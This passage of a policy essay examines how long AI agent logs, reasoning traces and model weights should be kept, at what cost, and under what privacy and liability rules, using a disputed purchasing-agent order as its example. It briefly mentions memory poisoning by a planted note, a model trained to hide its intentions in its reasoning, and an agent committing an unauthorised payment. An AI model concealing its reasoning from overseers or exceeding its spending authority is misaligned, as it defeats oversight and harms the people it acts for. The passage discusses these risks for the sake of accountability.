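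The duty to keep records before any dispute arises is easier to copy. It would have preserved the input to the hinge order whether or not the purchasing manager expected a lawsuit. The main difficulty is enforcement. The SEC has a register of a few thousand brokerage firms and can inspect them without waiting for a complaint. No authority knows who runs agents, so a small company could ignore the duty for years without anyone noticing.

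An agency like the NTSB could also investigate only the most serious agent incidents, because there could be too many to examine them all. The NTSB handles well over a thousand aviation accidents and incidents a year, most of them involving small aircraft. Agents could produce that many disputed orders in a day, and studying a single incident at OpenAI took three outside investigators six days. For a loss of €96,000, it would be more realistic for inspectors to check whether companies keep their logs and for the companies' own experts to interpret those logs.

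Section 1154 is the hardest of these rules to apply to AI agents. Claimants in an air crash lawsuit who can't get the voice recording still have the flight data and the wreckage. An agent's transcript contains both its actions and the conversation around them. A similar ban on discovery would protect customers' private messages and the operator's trade secrets, but it would deprive an injured person of the main evidence. Sealing the transcript and limiting its use to the case would protect much of the same information with less harm to the claimant's case.

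Privacy is also a bigger problem for agents than for aircraft. A voice recorder records a few employees who know it is there, and it normally erases their words within hours or a day. An agent that reads company email may log messages from customers and suppliers who have never heard of it, and its logs would have to last for months to be useful. The FAA's policy of not using voice recordings to punish pilots would not protect these people. A similar policy would still be useful inside an operator, where the purchasing manager may be more willing to report the agent's mistake if her employer cannot use the log to discipline her.

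## Proposals for a retention duty and their costs

Researchers who have proposed record-keeping for AI agents largely agree on saving the model's input and output text, the tool calls, and the versions of everything involved. They say much less about how long to keep these records and what should happen to companies that don't keep them. Storing the text is cheap. The harder objections concern the privacy of the people whose words are in the logs and how opposing parties could use the logs in court.

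### What the proposals would keep

Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period similar to Anthropic's 30 days, with an extension if someone needs to investigate. They would allow longer storage from the start for riskier uses, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions or can make purchases through a user's accounts. The hinge agent would qualify for longer storage because it places orders.

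Pustozerova and colleagues say that even the six-month retention period in the EU's AI Act may be too short, because an attacker can corrupt an agent's memory gradually and the logs may expire before anyone notices. They leave open how much activity before and after an incident a company should log. They also point out that the Act's duty to report incidents begins only once harm has occurred. If the manufacturer found a planted note in the agent's memory before the agent acted on it, the duty would not apply.

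*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) proposes guidelines for monitoring agents and other AI systems in use. Companies would record inputs, outputs, model versions and settings, keep a dated history of every change, and monitor riskier systems in more detail. The guidelines also cover organisational details such as who approved a deployment and which safeguards it changed. In the hinge case, these records would show who decided that large orders needed no approval.

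Article 21(2) of the EU AI Act lets an authority demand the logs of a high-risk system, but *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) notes that for most such systems the provider decides how detailed the logs are. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore overstates what EU law requires when it describes regulators as converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) finds a similar gap in the American rules for brokers, which do not settle whether an agent's prompts, memory changes and reasoning are records that a firm must keep.

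| Proposal | What to keep | How long | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ezell and colleagues | Inputs and outputs of every component, tool details, change logs | Default period, longer for risky uses or an investigation | Investigators, on request |
| Pustozerova and colleagues | Full context, reasoning, memory reads and writes, delegation | Left open; six months may be too short | Depends on the purpose; public reports contain less |
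| Sidhu and colleagues | Inputs, outputs, versions, settings, organisational changes | Balances investigation against data protection | People whose role requires it |
| Anthropic's commitment on old models | Model weights | Life of the company | No promise of outside access |

None of these is binding. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that, without regulation, their framework depends on companies adopting it voluntarily, and Anthropic's commitment specifies no consequence for breaking it.

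### Investigation boards and outside custodians

Other proposals concentrate on who investigates. In 2024 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended an independent agency to find the root causes of significant AI incidents. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would give a government agency the authority to obtain the information it needs and to demand better security from AI providers. A framework for Utah from the Aspen Policy Academy, a training programme, relies more on cooperation. Companies testing AI under the state's supervision would pledge to publish what investigators find, according to StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?*

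*Beyond Training* (2026) argues for separating operators, regulators and investigators, as aviation does, because otherwise operators tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicise them. The Future Society, a policy organisation, recommends a statutory right of access to incident data, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026). That right would have helped the outside investigators at OpenAI, who could see only what the company chose to provide. It would not help an investigation board if an ordinary operator had deleted its logs before the board heard of the incident, so for the board to be effective, operators must also have a duty to retain records.

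*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes an "interaction recorder" modelled on aircraft recorders. It is optional for the parties and stores an encrypted copy of specified events, which can be opened only on terms set in advance. A separate record holds a hash of each event for checking the copy later. The recorder could suit two companies whose agents trade with each other, but a stranger harmed by an agent would have had no chance to agree to the terms.

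An outside custodian could solve that problem. Suppose the manufacturer gives its auditor an encrypted copy of its log and splits the key into three parts, any two of which open the file. The manufacturer, the auditor and an arbitration body each hold one part. The auditor and the arbitration body can open the log together if the manufacturer refuses, but neither can read it alone. The arrangement only protects records that already exist, so someone still has to check that the scaffolding sends the auditor everything.

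### Old model versions

A saved input is much more useful if investigators can still run the model that received it. According to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a released model, and requests to a retired model fail. Claude Opus 4.1 was available for a year and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 14 months.

Suppose the hinge agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and placed its order on December 5, 2026. Anthropic plans to retire that model on January 22, 2027. If the supplier's lawyer writes 45 days after the order, the parties have three days left to rerun it on that model. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the versions they manage, so the model may remain available longer there, although the software around it can differ.

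In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on past models and the possibility that models have interests of their own, but not incident investigation. The commitment keeps replay possible but does not give a court or an injured person access to a retired model. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, notes the objection that the promise ends with the company and suggests arranging for others to take over the weights if necessary.

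An agent's behaviour depends on more than its weights. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between an output and the exact model, settings, retrieved data and serving software that produced it. Without this link, an investigator has to take the developer's word that the model being tested is the one involved in the incident. A developer could provide part of the link by signing each response together with a code that identifies the version and settings in use.

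Anthropic's newest API version no longer accepts a temperature setting, so investigators also have less control over a replay. They cannot reduce the role of chance and have to rely on repeated runs.

### A schedule for the hinge order

How long to keep a log depends on how long people take to notice an error. Suppose the chance of noticing one is the same every day, and people find half of all errors within m days. The share they find within t days is then

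1 − 2^(−t/m).

| Logs kept for | Half of errors found within 60 days | Half found within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 29% | 6% |
| 6 months | 88% | 29% |
| 12 months | 99% | 50% |
| 3 years | Nearly 100% | 88% |

These delays are assumed, but they show why one retention period won't suit every agent. A supplier complains about a wrong order within weeks, whereas a wrong price in a contract may go unnoticed until the next order or the annual accounts. A reasonable schedule would therefore have three tiers.

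| What the agent can do | Full inputs and outputs | Log of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Only read and draft | 30 days | 6 months |
| Spend money, change business records or write to outsiders | 12 months | 3 years |
| Injure people, or decide about jobs, credit or benefits | 3 years | 3 years |

The purchasing agent belongs in the middle tier. The top tier's three-year retention period matches the time limit for an injured person to sue under the EU's Product Liability Directive.

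The details of a retention duty also depend on how quickly each record disappears. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank nine layers of evidence by how long they last, from the chips' working memory, which can change within a single request, to the training data. The full input to a model call is in the second shortest-lived layer and is usually lost unless the software saves it at the time, so a duty that began only after an incident would miss it. To preserve the most durable evidence, such as weights and training data, a duty would have to cover developers as well as operators, because that evidence usually stays with the developer, where the company that first notices the harm cannot reach it.

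| Record | Who keeps it | Routine period | Once someone reports a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction, full input and output of each model call, reasoning trace or summary | Manufacturer | 12 months | Copy the night's session at once |
| The same calls, with the full reasoning trace | Developer | 30 days | Freeze for 90 days on request |
| Tool calls, results, sign-ins and approvals | Manufacturer | 3 years | Suspend deletion |
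| Price list and contract entry as the agent found them | Manufacturer | 12 months | Copy both |
| Agent's memory | Manufacturer | Every change for 12 months | Copy before the next run |
| System prompt, scaffolding and list of tools | Manufacturer | Every version until 3 years after its last use | Copy before any repair |
| Screenshots | Manufacturer | 30 days; order confirmations 12 months | Keep all from that night |
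| Order form | Ordering vendor, under its contract | Every version for 12 months | Keep the version in use that night |
| Hash of each day's log | Auditor | 3 years | Compare with the exported log |
| Model weights and serving software | Developer | 3 years after retirement | Let investigators run the model |

The trigger in the last column is a report of a loss or a serious malfunction, whether or not anyone expects a lawsuit. In the hinge case, the trigger would be the supplier's refusal to cancel on the first morning. The manufacturer would keep the copies until the dispute ended, or for a year if nobody made a claim.

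The developer's freeze separates keeping a record from disclosing it. The supplier, which has no contract with the developer, could ask the developer to keep the night's prompts without gaining the right to read them. The supplier would then have 90 days to get a court order. American law has a similar rule for government investigators, who can require an email provider to preserve a customer's records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while they seek a warrant or court order.

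To make the schedule binding, the law would need to let regulators fine companies for missing records without proving what the records said, as the SEC does with brokers' messages.

### What storage costs

Suppose a larger operator's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day. Each task takes 20 model calls with an average of 10,000 tokens each, or about 0.8 MB of text at four bytes per token. A year's text then takes up

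10,000 × 0.8 MB × 365 ≈ 2.9 TB.

If the agents also save 50 MB of screenshots per task, the total is about 185 TB. A trillion-parameter model takes up 2 TB at two bytes per parameter. The prices below are based on $23 per terabyte per month for immediate access and $1 for a deep archive, roughly Amazon's usual US list prices. Retrieving files from the archive takes hours and costs extra.

| What is stored | Size | Immediate access, per year | Deep archive, per year |
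|---|---|---|---|
| One year's text | 2.9 TB | $810 | $35 |
| One year's text and screenshots | 185 TB | $51,000 | $2,200 |
| Weights of one model | 2 TB | $550 | $24 |

Storing the text costs about a fiftieth of a cent per task. The operator could reduce this, because each call usually repeats the earlier conversation. If the input grows by the same amount with each of the 20 calls, storing only the new text takes less than a tenth of the space, and software can still rebuild every input exactly. Screenshots are the main expense, but keeping just 2 MB per task, enough for the confirmation pages, would cost about $2,000 a year instead of $50,000.

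Storing an old model is also cheap, but keeping it ready to run costs about $1,150 a day, or $420,000 a year, if it needs 16 chips at $3 per chip-hour. Anthropic likewise calls preserving weights "low-cost" but says the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in line with their number. A duty should therefore require developers to preserve old models and start them up for investigators when necessary, not to keep them all running permanently.

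### Objections to keeping records longer

**Privacy.** The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets companies keep personal data only as long as the purpose requires. People can also ask a company to erase their data. Suppose the sales representative who sent the new price list asks the manufacturer to delete her email from the agent's log. The manufacturer can refuse to the extent that a law requires it to keep the log or that it needs the email for a legal claim. The exception for claims clearly helps once the supplier has refused to cancel, but it is a weak basis for storing every email for years in case a dispute arises.

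A specific legal duty would therefore resolve part of the conflict, but it has to be proportionate. A 2006 EU directive required phone and internet companies to keep data about everyone's communications, though not the content, for six months to two years. The Court of Justice struck it down in 2014 in *Digital Rights Ireland*, partly because it covered people with no link to serious crime and set too few limits on the authorities' access. Agent logs also contain the content of communications. A logging duty would be easier to defend if it covered only agents that can act, set short retention periods for the most personal material and allowed outside access only with a court order or for a defined investigation.

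Technical measures help too. The manufacturer could replace names with codes, since an investigator needs the words "box of ten" more than the name of the person who typed them. Sidhu and colleagues recommend such measures but acknowledge that collecting less data can leave too little detail to trace an incident. Encryption lets a company erase an entry by destroying its key, but in Bindschaedler and colleagues' system, software can recreate each entry's key from a master key for the whole period. Erasing one email would therefore mean replacing the master key and protecting the other entries again. They do not claim that this satisfies the GDPR, because compliance depends partly on what the remaining data reveals.

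Keeping transcripts for 12 months instead of 30 days means a thief can copy about 12 times as much data. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents write to a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite, and recommends selective logging and controlled access. The manufacturer could encrypt logs after 30 days and store the decryption key separately. It should also remove passwords and access keys before saving anything. If it replaces each one with its own code, investigators can still tell whether the agent used the same password or key twice.

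**Small operators.** If the furniture manufacturer's agent handles 50 tasks a day, a year's text takes up about 15 GB and costs $4 to store. The main burden is setting up the log, answering erasure requests and noticing when the logging fails. Most small companies would do this badly on their own. The law could instead require vendors of agent software to turn on logging by default, so the customer would only have to keep it on and export the session after an incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun likewise think the main difficulty is making such preparation cheap and automatic enough for companies to use. A company that writes its own scaffolding, as the manufacturer did, would still have to build the log itself, but it already employs an engineer who can do that.

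All three objections justify keeping some records for a shorter time, but none justifies failing to keep a copy after an incident. The security objection also concerns who has access, because each additional person who can open the store could misuse it or lose a password.

### Zero data retention and the incentive to log less

A hospital or law firm has good reasons to want zero data retention. Its prompts can contain medical histories or clients' secrets. If the developer keeps another copy, a hacker could steal it, an opposing party in a lawsuit could subpoena it, or a court could order the developer to preserve it, as happened in the copyright case against OpenAI. Ezell and colleagues accept that zero data retention may make a full investigation impossible, and suggest that strict eligibility rules could at least reduce misuse.

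A ban on zero data retention would go too far, because the operator can still keep the full record itself. It would be better to allow zero data retention only if the operator logs every input and output and keeps the logs for the period its tier requires. Meeting this condition would also give the operator an answer for federal prosecutors, who may ask why it chose the arrangement.

The developer could still provide an independent check on the operator's log by keeping only a hash of each input and output. For 10,000 tasks a day with 20 calls each, two 32-byte hashes per call take up 12.8 MB a day, or less than 5 GB a year. After an incident, the operator would produce the text and the developer would confirm that it matched. The software should add a random number, which the operator keeps, before calculating each hash, so that no one else can guess a short prompt and test the guess against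 the hash. But if the operator loses the text, the developer cannot recover it from the hash.

Some operators would prefer that no record exist, so the fine has to cover records that a company never created. The law can also make logs more valuable to the operator. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts notes that this makes other defences, such as lack of foreseeability, more important, and that a company may need monitoring logs and evidence of human oversight to show it took reasonable care. This gives careful companies a reason to keep records, but careless ones have less to gain, so this incentive won't replace a fine.

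### Objections to who may see the records

People may write less openly if a court can read their words. The purchasing manager might stop telling the agent why she distrusts a supplier, or use a private chatbot that her employer does not log. After an incident, engineers might avoid writing down what they think went wrong. European aviation law addresses this reluctance after incidents by combining mandatory and voluntary reporting, removing names from reports, and protecting people who report honest mistakes. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest a similar approach for the AI Act.

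Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes a broader version in which companies that accept audits and disclose information receive immunity from liability. This could make companies more open, but it would take compensation away from the people their agents harm. Protecting engineers' accounts of an incident while leaving the activity log available to the injured party would take away much less compensation. When logging is automatic, the log's contents do not depend on anyone's willingness to speak.

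Reasoning traces are a partial exception. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers penalised a model during training for writing about cheating, and the model learned to hide its intentions. A developer that expected traces to appear in court might train its models to write harmless-looking ones. This is a reason to forbid such training, or at least require developers to disclose it. Keeping traces secret would protect their value only if developers had no other motive to make them look harmless, such as avoiding embarrassment with customers.

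Disclosure also creates risks for the company. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker could cause an incident just to force the victim to reveal confidential information in its report. They propose giving different readers different amounts of detail, with only broad categories in public reports. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) sets the level of detail by role. Developers would see detailed records, auditors would see versions, permissions and overrides, and an affected person would see only the action that concerned them, its stated basis, the responsible provider and the available remedy.

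That last view would be too narrow for the supplier, because it would show the order for 4,800 boxes, which the supplier already has, but not the input that might explain it. A court could let an independent expert read the full session and report on the relevant parts, which would keep the manufacturer's other prices and suppliers confidential. These objections apply equally to a day-old log and a three-year-old one, so a shorter retention period would not resolve them.

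### Strict liability as an alternative

Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for harm it caused even if it was not careless. Supporters argue that this spares victims from searching for evidence they can't get. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, proposes strict liability for frontier AI because "victims can't prove what they can't see". *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, recommends it for high-risk systems, with a single operator responsible to the victim. According to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*, the study found both the new Product Liability Directive and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive inadequate for such systems.

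The argument is strong where the harm is plain from the outside. If the motorised bed closes on a customer's arm, the customer would need to prove only that the bed caused the injury and how bad it was. Strict liability would also weaken the incentive to lose incriminating logs, because evidence of carelessness would no longer decide the case. Even under existing law, courts can sometimes infer fault without logs. Anat Lior, a law professor, told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026) that if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that alone.

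Strict liability still requires proof of what caused the harm. If the manufacturer says the customer pressed the button herself, the log may be the only way to find out. Strict liability also doesn't settle how the companies behind an agent should share the cost. The operator that paid the victim would still need records of the inputs and versions to recover money from the developer or the scaffolding's author. Bertolini's proposal to hold a single operator liable would spare the victim this dispute by leaving it to companies that can better afford experts.

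Disputes over purchases also raise the question of what the agent had permission to do. *Acting with AI* (2026) discusses an agent that commits its user to a five-figure sponsorship after a general request to arrange meetings and speaking opportunities. The paper argues that such a request should not authorise the payment, and that companies may be liable if they gave the agent no spending cap or confirmation step. Its main evidence is the complete log of instructions, reasoning and tool calls. In the hinge dispute, the parties may similarly disagree about whether the purchasing manager's instruction covered an order for €96,000.

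*Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) also argues against imposing strict liability on all AI, even though it is often hard to prove that an AI system was negligent or defective. The main proposals for strict liability are narrower and would not cover an ordinary purchasing agent. A no-fault compensation fund, the "net" in the report by Americans for Responsible Innovation, could pay victims without anyone being found responsible. Under either approach, the manufacturer's engineer would still need the input from the night of the order to decide whether to repair the scaffolding, rewrite the system prompt or change the model.
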